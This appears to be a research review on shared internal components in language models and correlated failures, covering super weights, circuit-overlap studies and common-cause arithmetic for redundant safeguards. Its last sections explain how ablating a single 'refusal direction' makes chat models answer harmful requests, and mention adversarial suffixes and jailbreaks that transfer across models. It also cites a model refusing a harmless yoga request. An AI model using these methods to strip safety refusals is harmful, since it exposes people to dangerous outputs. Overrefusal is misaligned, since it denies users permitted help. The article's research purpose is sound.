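# Shared Circuitry in AI Models and Correlated Failures

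## What do shared components and correlated failures mean?

A neural network that has learned many tasks uses many of the same internal parts for all of them. Researchers who study shared circuitry want to know whether this reuse makes the network's abilities and safeguards fail together when someone attacks or damages one of those parts. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set to zero one of the roughly seven billion numbers that make up Mistral-7B, an open language model. The model's accuracy fell from 80.3% to 25.6% on school science questions and from 75.3% to 49.5% on an unrelated test of what pronouns refer to. On both tests, the damaged model did no better than guessing.

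### How a transformer layer works

Almost every large language model is a transformer. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). Each vector passes through a stack of layers, 96 in OpenAI's GPT-3, and every layer adds something to it. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into a score for every token that could come next. The network's weights are the numbers fixed by training, and its activations are the numbers it computes as it processes text.

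A layer contains two kinds of component: attention heads, which work side by side, and an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron), which comes after them. If x is the stream as it enters the layer, then, leaving out some rescaling,

x′ = x + (the sum of all the heads' outputs on x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

and x″ goes on to the next layer. Only the heads move information between tokens. In "The Colosseum is in", a head working at "in" can give a high attention weight to "Colosseum", read part of the stream there, and add what it read to the stream at "in", where the model has to predict the next word. The MLP block works on each position alone. It spreads the vector out over a wider set of neurons, passes each through a non-linear function and adds the result back.

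*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and every layer communicates through it. What one component writes to the stream stays available to all later components unless something deletes it. The stream is also narrow, since an MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers have about 100 neurons for every dimension available to carry their output. Some sharing is therefore part of the architecture, and only sharing beyond this minimum is informative.

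### Circuits, directions and superposition

A circuit is the small set of components causally responsible for a behaviour. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a simple hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", a single neuron responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize", and no other component contributes. Real circuits are messier, and researchers who publish one do not usually claim that it is the smallest set that could produce the behaviour.

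Researchers usually measure the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. Two circuits of 20 components each, with 10 in common, have an index of 10/30, or 0.33. Some overlap occurs by chance. If two circuits each contained a random tenth of a model's components, about 1% of the components would be in both and 19% in at least one, giving an index of about 0.05. Li and Subramani (2026) found overlaps well above that even between circuits for unrelated tasks in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*.

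Components pass information to each other as vectors, and a concept or behaviour often corresponds to a direction, meaning a vector whose presence or strength in the activations tracks it. If two features are present with strengths a₁ and a₂, the activation vector is roughly a₁W₁ + a₂W₂, where W₁ and W₂ are their directions. This is why arithmetic on word vectors can work, with "king" minus "man" plus "woman" giving "queen". A layer can hold more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call this superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions, which worked when each feature was rarely active, though with some interference between features.

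### Ablation and activation patching

A component may be active during a task that does not need it, so researchers intervene to test whether the task depends on it. In ablation, they remove the contribution of a component or direction and see what stops working. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset, which Heimersheim and Nanda consider slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside a network. Both methods disturb everything the component was carrying and can push the network into states unlike any it normally enters.

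Activation patching is more selective. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining these methods to non-experts, explains it with three runs. The model first completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", then "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In the third run, it gets the Colosseum prompt again, but the experimenter replaces the activation at one layer and position with the corresponding activation from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation carried enough information to change it. Whatever the two prompts share, such as the English language and the question of place, stays constant, so the test does not measure its effect. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead locate where the model represents the language.

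Copying an activation from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether it is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while copying its corrupted version into an intact run tests whether the behaviour depends on it. If either of two heads can perform a task, corrupting one at a time leaves the output unchanged, so the test for necessity misses both. The test for sufficiency misses both when the task requires the two heads together, because restoring only one does not bring the behaviour back. Some models also have backup heads that become active only when the usual ones fail, so ablation can understate what a component normally contributes. A study that runs only one kind of test may therefore overlook a shared component.

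### Components, directions, weights and whole models

Two tasks share a component when the same head or MLP block belongs to both tasks' circuits. This measure is coarse because two tasks can use different neurons within the same block. Ablating the block would then harm both tasks, even though they share little computation. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, has only 234 components, whereas the models Li and Subramani studied have between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons each.

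Behaviours can also share a direction within a component's output. A block may serve two tasks through unrelated directions, so an attack that suppresses one direction could leave the other task unaffected. Several components can also write along the same direction, so that a behaviour depends heavily on that direction but not on any single component.

The Mistral-7B case concerns a single weight. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that removing as little as one parameter could destroy a model's ability to generate text. Apple, whose researchers did the work, describes the mechanism in a summary titled *The Super Weight*. The weight sits in an MLP block, usually an early one, and produces an unusually large activation that persists through the later layers whatever the prompt. This activation suppresses the scores of stopwords, which are very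 common words such as "the". Without it, those scores rise sharply and words with content become less likely. Removing thousands of other outlier weights, some of them larger, does only slight harm. The two test scores in Mistral-7B therefore probably fell because the model lost something that all its text depends on. The result is poor evidence that science questions and pronouns share any more specific machinery.

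It is also unclear how general super weights are. Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the largest weights in five models for which they had no published coordinates, with no effect. They conclude that size is the wrong way to find super weights, which leaves open whether those models have any. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched by effect instead. They added noise to a model's input, ranked the neurons by how much their activations changed, and switched neurons off from the top of the list until perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, had risen at least tenfold. They report small critical sets across 21 models, including instruction-tuned versions of two Llama models in which the search by size had found nothing. In a 70-billion-parameter model, the set had three neurons. With two of them off, the model still ranked "Paris" first as the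 capital of France, at 46%. With the third off as well, the probability fell to 0.0005%, so damage to shared parts can evidently have little visible effect until the last of them fails.

Finally, many products can share a whole pretrained model, because training a large one from scratch is expensive. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists correlated failure as an open problem for this reason. Groups of AI agents built from similar or identical learned components might all fail in the same way, in safety as well as in capability. As evidence, the paper cites jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. The same jailbreaks often work on different models. The natural defence is to make the agents more diverse, but the paper leaves open whether different personalities, ethical principles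 or fine-tuning would be enough.

### The arithmetic of common causes

Two failures are correlated when they happen together more often than they would if they were independent. Suppose a model is trained to refuse harmful requests, a separate filter checks its answers, and each misses 5% of harmful requests. If the misses are independent, both fail on 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of harmful requests.

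Now let a fifth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables both, perhaps a blind spot in the pretrained model from which a developer built them. The shared cause strikes 0.2 × 0.05 = 1% of the time, and each safeguard fails for reasons of its own 4% of the time. Both fail in about

0.2 × 0.05 + 0.04² = 0.0116

or 1.16% of cases, more than four and a half times the independent figure. Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model. Its general form is βp + ((1 − β)p)², where p is each safeguard's failure rate and β is the fraction of failures with a shared cause.

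The shared cause accounts for 1 percentage point of that 1.16%, so reducing other failures helps little. Halving each safeguard's separate failures lowers the total only to 1.04%. Adding a third safeguard of the same quality, exposed to the same shared cause, lowers it to 1.01%, whereas three independent safeguards would all fail in 0.0125% of cases. When β reaches 1, the shared part is a single point of failure, meaning its failure disables everything that depends on it, and the second safeguard adds no protection.

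*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies the same reasoning to methods for making AI systems safe. If ten methods each failed with probability 0.1 and their failures were independent, all ten would fail together in one case in ten billion. If their failures were perfectly correlated, all ten would fail together in one case in ten, and a single method with a failure probability of 0.01 would protect better.

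Nuclear engineers have dealt with this problem since the 1970s. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) defines common-cause failure as the failure of several redundant components from a shared cause within the period under study. The cause can lie outside the components, as with poor maintenance. The NRC does not let a plant's operator rule out a common cause by showing that the backup still worked after the first component failed. The same caution applies to AI safeguards. If a filter catches one request that the model should have refused, the filter and the model may still share a weakness that another request would expose.

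### Three claims and the evidence for them

Arguments about shared circuitry often conflate three claims: that two behaviours share components, that their failures are correlated, and that the sharing causes the correlation.

To show that two behaviours share circuitry, researchers must show that the circuits overlap more than chance would predict and that the common components matter to both behaviours. Removing any large part of a network hurts performance somewhat, so Li and Subramani compare ablating a circuit with ablating a random set of components outside it that has the same size and the same mix of attention heads and MLP blocks. Only the extra loss of accuracy from ablating the circuit counts as evidence that the task needs it.

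Correlation is a property of behaviour, so a tester can measure it without examining the model's internals. The tester runs both safeguards on the same inputs and compares the rate of joint failure with the product of the separate failure rates. But failures can be correlated even when the safeguards share no components, because some inputs are harder for both. If half of all requests are easy and half are hard, and each safeguard misses 1% of the easy ones and 9% of the hard ones, each misses 5% overall. Even if their failures are independent within each group, both fail on 0.41% of requests, rather than the 0.25% expected if they were independent overall. Many of the common weaknesses that Dung and Mai discuss are also external to the model, such as developers' reluctance to accept lower performance in exchange for safety.

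Testing the causal claim requires intervening on the shared part. If the claim is true, damaging that part should make both behaviours fail, while equal damage elsewhere should not. Using activation patching to restore it during an attack should bring both behaviours back. Li and Subramani also define a specificity gap, which is the accuracy a task loses when researchers ablate its own circuit minus the average accuracy it loses when they ablate other tasks' circuits. A gap near zero suggests that the circuit consists largely of parts that every task needs, rather than parts specific to one task or a related pair.

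The experimenters changed only one weight in Mistral-7B, setting it to zero, so that change caused the resulting damage. But the weight may play no part in the ordinary mistakes that the intact model makes on the same two tests. When a jailbreak works on several models, their failures clearly coincide, but the cause could be a shared pretrained component or training on similar text. Only an intervention could separate these two effects.

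## How much internal machinery do different tasks share, and what happens when it is damaged?

Early circuit research described one task at a time, and critics objected that each circuit might explain nothing beyond its own task. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) responded in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* by comparing two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, an OpenAI model from 2019. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model reads that Matthew and Robert were at school and that Robert gave a ring to someone, and it must supply "Matthew". In Colored Objects, it reads a list such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and must give the colour of one of them.

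The model handles both sentences in three similar steps, although they look unrelated. One group of heads detects a repeated word, "Robert" in the first task and "pencil" in the second. Another group uses the repetition to steer the mover heads, which copy a word from the prompt into the answer. The tasks differ only in how the mover heads are steered. In IOI, inhibition heads steer them away from the repeated name, so they copy the other name. In Colored Objects, content gatherer heads steer them towards the object in the question. When Merullo and colleagues kept the most important 2% of heads at each stage, 25 heads were in both circuits, four were only in the IOI circuit and three were only in the Colored Objects circuit. The overlap was 25 out of 32 heads, or 78%.

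The researchers interpreted this overlap as reuse of one algorithm, and an intervention supported that interpretation. GPT-2 Medium names the right colour only 49.6% of the time. Its inhibition heads are active during the task, but they spread their signal over all the colours instead of only the wrong ones. When the researchers adjusted four heads in the middle layers to behave as they would in IOI, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and later heads changed as expected from the IOI circuit. The intervention is better evidence than the overlap because changing shared components had a predictable effect on the second task.

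The 78% figure has a narrow scope, however. Merullo and colleagues chose two tasks they expected to need similar processing, and they patched only attention heads, so the figure excludes MLP blocks. They also point out that circuits for different tasks do not always overlap this much. In GPT-2 Small, the circuit for choosing a year later than a given one shares essentially no heads with the IOI circuit.

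### Six tasks in five models

Li and Subramani studied six tasks, including some that seem unlikely to share an algorithm. The tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard parts of a set of school science questions. The study used five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters.

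For each of 1,000 examples of a task, Li and Subramani scored every component and kept the top tenth as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of these example circuits. Patching every component separately would have been slow, so they used two approximations, EAP-IG and RelP, to compute the scores. Both compare a normal prompt with an altered one and multiply the change in a component's activation by an estimate of how strongly the correct answer's score depends on it. EAP-IG averages this sensitivity over several points between the two prompts, while RelP uses modified rules for passing credit for the answer back through the layers. They then set each circuit's outputs to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. They also repeated the whole procedure with individual MLP neurons.

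| Average result | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of an example's circuit that the task's circuit covers (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Accuracy lost beyond the random control, as a fraction of original accuracy | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap with zero ablation, in points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
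| Specificity gap with mean ablation, in points | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |

At the component level, ablating another task's circuit hurt a task about as much as ablating its own. The difference between the two was 5.4 points under RelP, and it came entirely from the two Gemma models, where it was about 13 points. In the other three models it was within about a point of zero. At the neuron level, a task lost far more accuracy from damage to its own circuit than from damage to another task's.

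Overlap is the most likely explanation. The component circuits of two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56 under EAP-IG and about 0.38 under RelP. For neurons, the index was at most 0.19 in every model, except between the two sets of science questions.

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six EAP-IG circuits. Fourteen were MLP blocks, half of the model's total. The other three were attention heads with general roles. One sends 76% of its attention to the marker that opens every text. Another sends 74% to the body of the prompt, a larger share than 99.9% of the model's heads, and much of that goes to the tokens the task needs, such as the digits in addition or the names in IOI. The third divides its attention between the opening marker and the body. Li and Subramani did not analyse what the 14 MLP blocks do, but they suggest general work such as storing knowledge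 and converting tokens into a usable form.

They also split each pair of circuits into a common core and the components exclusive to each task, this time counting only components that appeared in every example. For every task except addition, ablating the core did the most damage. Ablating a task's exclusive components usually hurt other tasks at least as much as the task itself. But ablating the components exclusive to addition cut accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. Some abilities therefore have machinery of their own, and damaging it does much less harm to other abilities.

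### Why the answer depends on the unit

An MLP block is a much larger unit than an attention head. Gemma 2 2B has 26 blocks with 9,216 neurons each. A tenth of its components is only about 23, and nearly all of those that EAP-IG selects are MLP blocks. Any two sets of 22 blocks out of 26 must share at least 18, which gives a Jaccard index of at least 0.69 whatever the tasks are. These circuits also leave too few other blocks for a random control with the same mix of components, so the comparison with a control is weak evidence in the Gemma models. In the Llama and Qwen results, which are more informative, the common core makes up a little under half of two circuits combined, and the specificity gap is still close to zero.

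Counting neurons avoids this problem, but a task's neuron circuit covers only about 4% of the neurons that matter on a typical example. Ablating the neuron circuit for IOI did not affect accuracy on IOI. Li and Subramani found a probable reason when they repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B with features, which are directions that a separately trained network extracts from the activations. The features common to most IOI examples represented the sentence template, while those that select the right name varied between examples. Feature circuits were otherwise about as specific as neuron circuits.

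Two abilities can evidently fail together even when their circuits share very few neurons. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating another task's neuron circuit reduced accuracy on the science and multiple-choice tasks by 26% to 31%, compared with 55% to 72% for ablating their own circuits. An average circuit in that model has over 2,000 neurons, and deleting that many probably disturbs the residual stream for everything downstream.

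The two attribution methods also disagree, which is a more serious objection. Their component circuits for the same task have a Jaccard index of only 0.23. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks resemble each other more than the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for one task do. Which components a circuit includes therefore depends more on the method than on the task, so the list of 17 common components, which comes from EAP-IG alone, is not definitive. The contrast between components and neurons is more reliable because it appears with both methods, but it is unknown whether it holds in models above 4 billion parameters or on tasks that take several steps.

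Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, examined whether language models separate grammar from reasoning and knowledge, as some neuroscientists believe the human brain does. Five tasks tested the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Five tested its use, such as recalling a capital city or tracking which box holds an object. In each of five models, with between 2 and 8 billion parameters, they looked for the smallest set of connections between components that preserved 85% of performance on a task while all other connections carried activations from an altered prompt. They then compared these sets across tasks.

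The circuits were small, from 0.71% of the model's connections for verb agreement to 3% for Colored Objects. The median Jaccard index between two tasks was 0.11. The overlap was above chance for nearly every pair, but far below what Li and Subramani found for components. Two formal tasks overlapped only slightly more, at 0.15. IOI, Colored Objects and a box-tracking task averaged 0.27, so the resemblance that Merullo and colleagues reported also appears here, but more weakly.

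Even so, every circuit included every MLP block, forming what Hanna and colleagues describe as an "MLP backbone" that runs through all the layers. The two studies are compatible because circuits for different tasks share these blocks but mostly use different connections into and out of them. When Hanna and colleagues excluded the backbone, the circuits shrank by half or more, but the median overlap fell only to 0.10.

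The researchers also ran each circuit on the other tasks, scoring it on a scale where 0 is the performance on altered prompts and 1 is the performance of the full model. The median score was 0.11 when both tasks were formal, 0.14 when both were functional, and 0.05 or less when the circuit came from one group and the task from the other. So the backbone is part of every circuit but cannot carry out any of the tasks alone. All the tasks depend on it, but this does not imply that the model solves them in the same way.

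### Specialised heads and common ones

Attention heads look more specialised than MLP blocks, especially when researchers compare only the most important heads. In *K-MSHC*, Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025) searched a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model 20 times for small sets of heads that support judging grammar, checking arithmetic and checking word problems. When they included weaker heads, the grammar and arithmetic circuits overlapped by about 20%. The strongest heads, which the search selected almost every time, barely overlapped between any two tasks, even between arithmetic and word problems.

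This result covers one model, and the search returned somewhat different heads each time, which suggests that several sets of heads can do the same job. Chowdhary and colleagues tested whether a simple classifier could tell correct statements from incorrect ones using the model's final activations, rather than scoring the model's own answers. A head might affect the classifier's accuracy without affecting what the model writes.

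*CASS* (2026), a paper on merging several trained models into one, reports a similar pattern. The 20% of heads most selective for each task overlapped little for many pairs of tasks and moderately for coding and mathematics. But the scores compare a head's contribution to one task with its own average contribution, so a head that contributes equally to every task scores close to zero and is left off the list of most selective heads. That list therefore cannot show how much a model depends on heads that serve every task.

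Tasks can also share a component even when searches return different sets of attention heads for them. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) examines contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to reuse material that happens to be in its prompt. Searches on tasks about different semantic relations returned different sets of heads, but these sets repeatedly contained a common component. Interventions on that component transferred from one family of relations to another. Transfer tests like this are more useful than comparing sets of heads for predicting which failures will coincide, because they measure how intervening on heads found with one behaviour affects another.

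### The same head can do different work

An attention head that two tasks share may do different things in each. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) found that when the same task was presented in two styles of prompt, an average of 73% of the heads of a certain type were the same, and these heads produced the same outputs in both styles. When different tasks used the same head, its outputs often differed.

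In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) used prompts that state which of the links A to B, B to C, and A to C exist. One instruction asks whether a path runs from A through B to C, and the other asks whether A connects directly to C. The stated links stay the same, so any internal change must come from the instruction. The researchers pushed a head's output slightly in either direction and measured the response in later parts of the model. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, a small open model, changing the instruction more than doubled one head's influence on a later head. The same head's influence on another later head reversed sign and fell almost to zero.

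Mohapatra and Bassett then edited an early activation in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B so that each model read a different fact from the one its written instruction asked about. The same heads began responding to the new fact, and their effects on later heads also changed. To measure this change, they built a linear map from one head's output to a later head's response, once with the edit and once without it. In Gemma, the map for the current condition, edited or unedited, predicted a separate response with 53.6% less error than the average of the two maps. In Qwen, the improvement was only 5.0%.

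Ablation removes all of a head's roles at once, whereas a misleading prompt might disrupt the head in one task and leave it working normally in another. Overlap between circuits therefore helps predict which tasks would get worse together if a component were deleted, but it is much less useful for predicting which would get worse together because of a bad input.

Several abilities may also depend on a shared component that stores none of them. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weight Patching* that a component can look important only because it combines or amplifies signals from earlier ones. They copied weights, one component at a time, from a model trained to follow instructions into its base model, and measured how much of the internal signature of instruction following each copy restored. The likely sources were in early layers, and heads in the middle layers gathered their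 signals and passed them on. Damage to heads like these could disable several abilities even if the weights that encode them are intact. A developer who wanted to change one of those abilities would need to find its source.

### Damage to single weights and small groups of neurons

The circuits that Li and Subramani ablated had tens of components or hundreds to thousands of neurons, so their results do not identify any single part whose loss would disable all six tasks. Research on super weights shows that removing just a few weights can severely damage a model. Subramanian and colleagues set two weights to zero in OLMo-1B, an open model with 1.28 billion parameters. Earlier researchers had located these weights from unusual spikes in activation. Perplexity rose from 13.09 to 47,951, and accuracy on the easy science questions fell from 60.6% to 27.0%, close to the 25% or so expected from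 guessing.

All five models with published positions broke down in this way, but the damage looked worse on some tests than on others. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose about 4,400-fold, while accuracy on the same questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. Multiple-choice scores alone greatly understate the damage, because a model can lose the ability to produce text and still rank four given answers better than chance.

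Subramanian and colleagues found no such weights when they searched five other models by weight size. One of these models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, has larger top weights than OLMo-1B, but zeroing the top two left its perplexity at 12.21.

Parts of the model outside the MLP blocks are similarly vulnerable. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models*, changed one parameter in the first layer of LLaMA-2-13B, in the step that rescales the residual stream before it enters the attention heads. Resetting the parameter to its initial value raised perplexity from 5.865 to 83,224, and multiplying it by ten raised perplexity to 4,363. Changing parameters at two other positions in the same step made no noticeable difference. All the heads in that layer receive the stream through this step, so a fault in it affects all of them.

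Larger models do not seem much harder to disable. Qin and colleagues had to switch off four neurons to disable a Llama model with about a billion parameters, and only seven for one with 70 billion. The number varied more between model families than with size, and disabling a 32-billion-parameter model derived from Qwen took 28. A model that depends on several neurons is slightly better protected than one that depends on a single weight, but this is very little protection for a network with tens of millions of neurons or more.

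Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a larger region serves many languages. They trained LLaMA-2 further on text in six languages and estimated how much the model's errors would increase without each parameter. Zeroing the most important 3% of parameters raised perplexity above 40,000 in all 11 languages they list, whereas zeroing a random 3% did little harm. In the 7-billion-parameter model, zeroing the most important parameters raised perplexity on Arabic from 6.8 to 127,208, while zeroing random ones raised it to 7.9. They also found regions tied to particular languages. Damage to the region they identified from Russian text also impaired the model on Ukrainian, a closely related language.

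Hanna and colleagues object that zeroing parameters can harm a model for reasons unrelated to what those parameters do, and that Zhang and colleagues did not check whether the damage was specific to language, so the region might be something that every ability needs. Zhang and colleagues' repair experiment addresses part of this objection. They zeroed the most important 1% of parameters in LLaMA-2-7B and retrained the model on Chinese text alone. After 2,000 samples, perplexity had returned to about 6 on Chinese and 14 on English, both close to normal. When they kept the zeroed parameters fixed, the model eventually relearned Chinese using its other parameters, but English perplexity was still above 5,000 after 200,000 samples.

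Zhang and colleagues found that damaging one region of a model disabled two languages, and that repairing it with text in one of them restored both. This is some of the best evidence that shared circuitry can cause failures to coincide. It does not settle whether the region is specific to language, because they measured only how well the model predicted text.

### Ablation and ordinary failures

Someone who can change a model's weights could set one to zero or delete an MLP block, and a hardware fault might do the same, but a prompt cannot. Training can do comparable harm when it targets the wrong positions. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 100 weights they ranked as the top super weights in OLMo-1B, its accuracy on the science questions fell to 25.3%. Training 4,096 random positions in the same layers raised accuracy from 60.65% to 64.18%, although they ran this comparison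 only once. Methods that edit a stored fact also change weights, and they may affect other tasks that use the same matrix.

Super weights appear to work normally on ordinary text. When Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 random passages through OLMo-1B, the same nine weight positions produced the largest spikes in activation every time. Weights that respond this consistently are a serious weakness if someone can alter them, but they are unlikely to cause the model's everyday mistakes.

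A user who can only write prompts can influence a model only through its activations, where the target is more likely to be a direction than a whole component. Li and Subramani therefore note that their findings apply less directly to safety methods that modify directions than to those that change whole components.

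## Does refusing harmful requests depend on one internal signal?

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and in many open models this behaviour depends heavily on one direction in the residual stream. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. In each model they found a direction that made the model answer harmful requests when removed and refuse harmless ones when added. If refusal depends on nothing else, disrupting that direction can make all of a model's safety refusals fail at once.

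### Finding and removing the direction

The method starts with a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, 128 of each. At a given layer and token position, the researchers average the residual stream over each set and subtract one average from the other:

r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions)

They calculated a candidate r at every layer and at each formatting token between the instruction and the answer. They then tested the candidates on separate examples and kept the most effective one.

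To remove the direction, they scaled r to length 1, written r̂, and changed each activation x to

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

The dot product r̂ · x measures how far x extends along the direction. The formula subtracts that part and leaves the rest of x unchanged. Arditi and colleagues applied it at every layer and position so that no later component could add the direction back. To add the direction, they used x′ = x + r at a single layer.

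The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but removing the direction made most of the models comply far more often. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. One Gemma model declined to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Other abilities changed little. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8% on a broad knowledge test without the direction and 79.9% with it. But scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. Arditi and colleagues note that TruthfulQA's questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes are close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

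One of their results does not fit a purely single-direction account. With the direction removed, Llama-2 70B gave harmful answers to 63% of a second set of requests when it ran without its usual system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), but to only 4% with it. For Qwen 72B, the figures were 79% without the system prompt and 78% with it. So written instructions can keep Llama-2 refusing when the direction is removed. Arditi and colleagues call their work an existence proof and acknowledge that the direction might represent harm or danger rather than refusal itself.

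### Other directions that control refusal

Even if one direction is enough to control refusal, others may control it too. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for others by starting from a random direction and training it until adding it produced refusals, removing it stopped them, and removing it barely changed the answers to harmless requests.

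They then searched for whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone with n dimensions contains every direction of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where the vectors b₁ to bₙ are at right angles to one another and the λs are zero or positive, with at least one above zero. In two dimensions, this is the quarter of a plane between two perpendicular arrows. The researchers sampled 256 directions from each cone and removed them one at a time. They found working cones with up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. The least effective directions became weaker as dimensions were added, though less so in larger Qwen models.

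A cone of refusal directions does not necessarily make refusal more robust. If removing any one direction stops refusal, the others are not acting as backups, and an attacker has more targets. The directions may also affect each other. Removing one direction from an activation leaves the component along a perpendicular direction unchanged at that layer, but later layers process the altered activation and can change both components. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other became weaker in later layers.

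The researchers therefore looked for directions that did not affect each other's strength at any layer, and found several. Removing any one of these alone led to fewer harmful answers than removing the original direction. In Gemma 2 2B, harmful answers increased with each additional direction removed, and removing four together had a larger effect than removing the original direction. Removing several averaged directions taken from different layers did not produce a similar increase. This is good evidence that partly separate mechanisms contribute to refusal. The model can also use at least one of these directions in practice, since the researchers found adversarial suffixes that suppressed it. But they trained every direction towards the same example answers, which they had produced with the original direction, so the search may have missed mechanisms that work differently.

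Their method also reduced side effects. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the averaged direction lowered the TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing the trained direction lowered it only to 56.7. Some of the damage from removing refusal therefore comes from an imprecise estimate of the direction, rather than from circuitry that refusal and truthfulness share.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline harmless requests, for example because they lack the necessary information, can't process audio, or have no personal history to describe. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. These include refusals to help with crime or hate speech, refusals of incomplete or impossible requests, and mistaken refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

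In Gemma, the directions for different kinds of refusal typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles. Crime and hate speech were close, at 0.92, while incomplete requests and mistaken refusals were unrelated, at −0.06. Sampling error cannot explain such differences, because directions estimated from separate samples of the same kind had an average similarity of about 0.96 or more.

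Even so, adding these directions had similar effects. As the strength increased, the model refused more harmful requests and more benign ones. At the highest strength, each of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of harmful requests and 93% of benign ones. The results at lower strengths are more informative, because the directions are hard to tell apart when the model refuses almost everything. The direction for questions that treat the model as a person produced refusal rates of 100% on harmful requests and 66% on benign ones. The crime direction produced almost the same rates, 98% and 66%, at half the strength. The directions differ in how strongly they act, but they lead to much the same trade-off. One exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which had almost no effect on Qwen's refusal rates.

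The choice of direction had more influence on the reason the model gave. Gemma always cited its own limitations with the direction for questions that treat the model as a person, and usually cited harm or ethics with most of the safety directions.

Removing a direction separated the kinds of refusal more clearly. After Joad and colleagues removed a safety direction from Gemma, it refused almost no requests about crime, hate speech and other inappropriate topics. It still refused 34% to 45% of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable, unsupported or addressed to it as a person. For Llama and Qwen, most of these rates were between about 30% and 50%, although two were below 20%. The researchers had chosen test requests that Gemma originally refused, so only the Gemma results show how refusals changed after the removal. More than half of Gemma's refusals of the incomplete, unanswerable, unsupported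 or personal requests also disappeared.

Results like these depend heavily on how researchers estimate the direction. In Gemma, two directions built from the same safety dataset removed 1.8% and 75.8% of refusals on a combined test. Joad and colleagues report that a direction built from all 11 kinds removed 70% to 87% of refusals, depending on the model. In their detailed results, however, these figures come from the best of several ways of choosing prompts, and the Qwen figure comes from one safety dataset alone. Directions built from an even mixture of all 11 kinds removed only 35% to 46% on average. When removing a direction leaves refusal intact, the estimate may be poor, so the failure is weak evidence for a separate mechanism. Still, the most effective direction in Gemma removed 97% of safety and content-policy refusals but only 41% of the others, so some of the separation is probably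 real.

### A shared core with specialised features

Joad and colleagues broke the activations down into 16,384 features to explain why different directions have such similar effects. For each kind of refusal, they ranked the features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful requests than on benign requests that the model answered. Any two kinds shared between 731 and 977 of their top 1,000 features, whereas two random sets of 1,000 would share about 61. Most of the rankings probably used the same benign requests, which would inflate the overlap somewhat.

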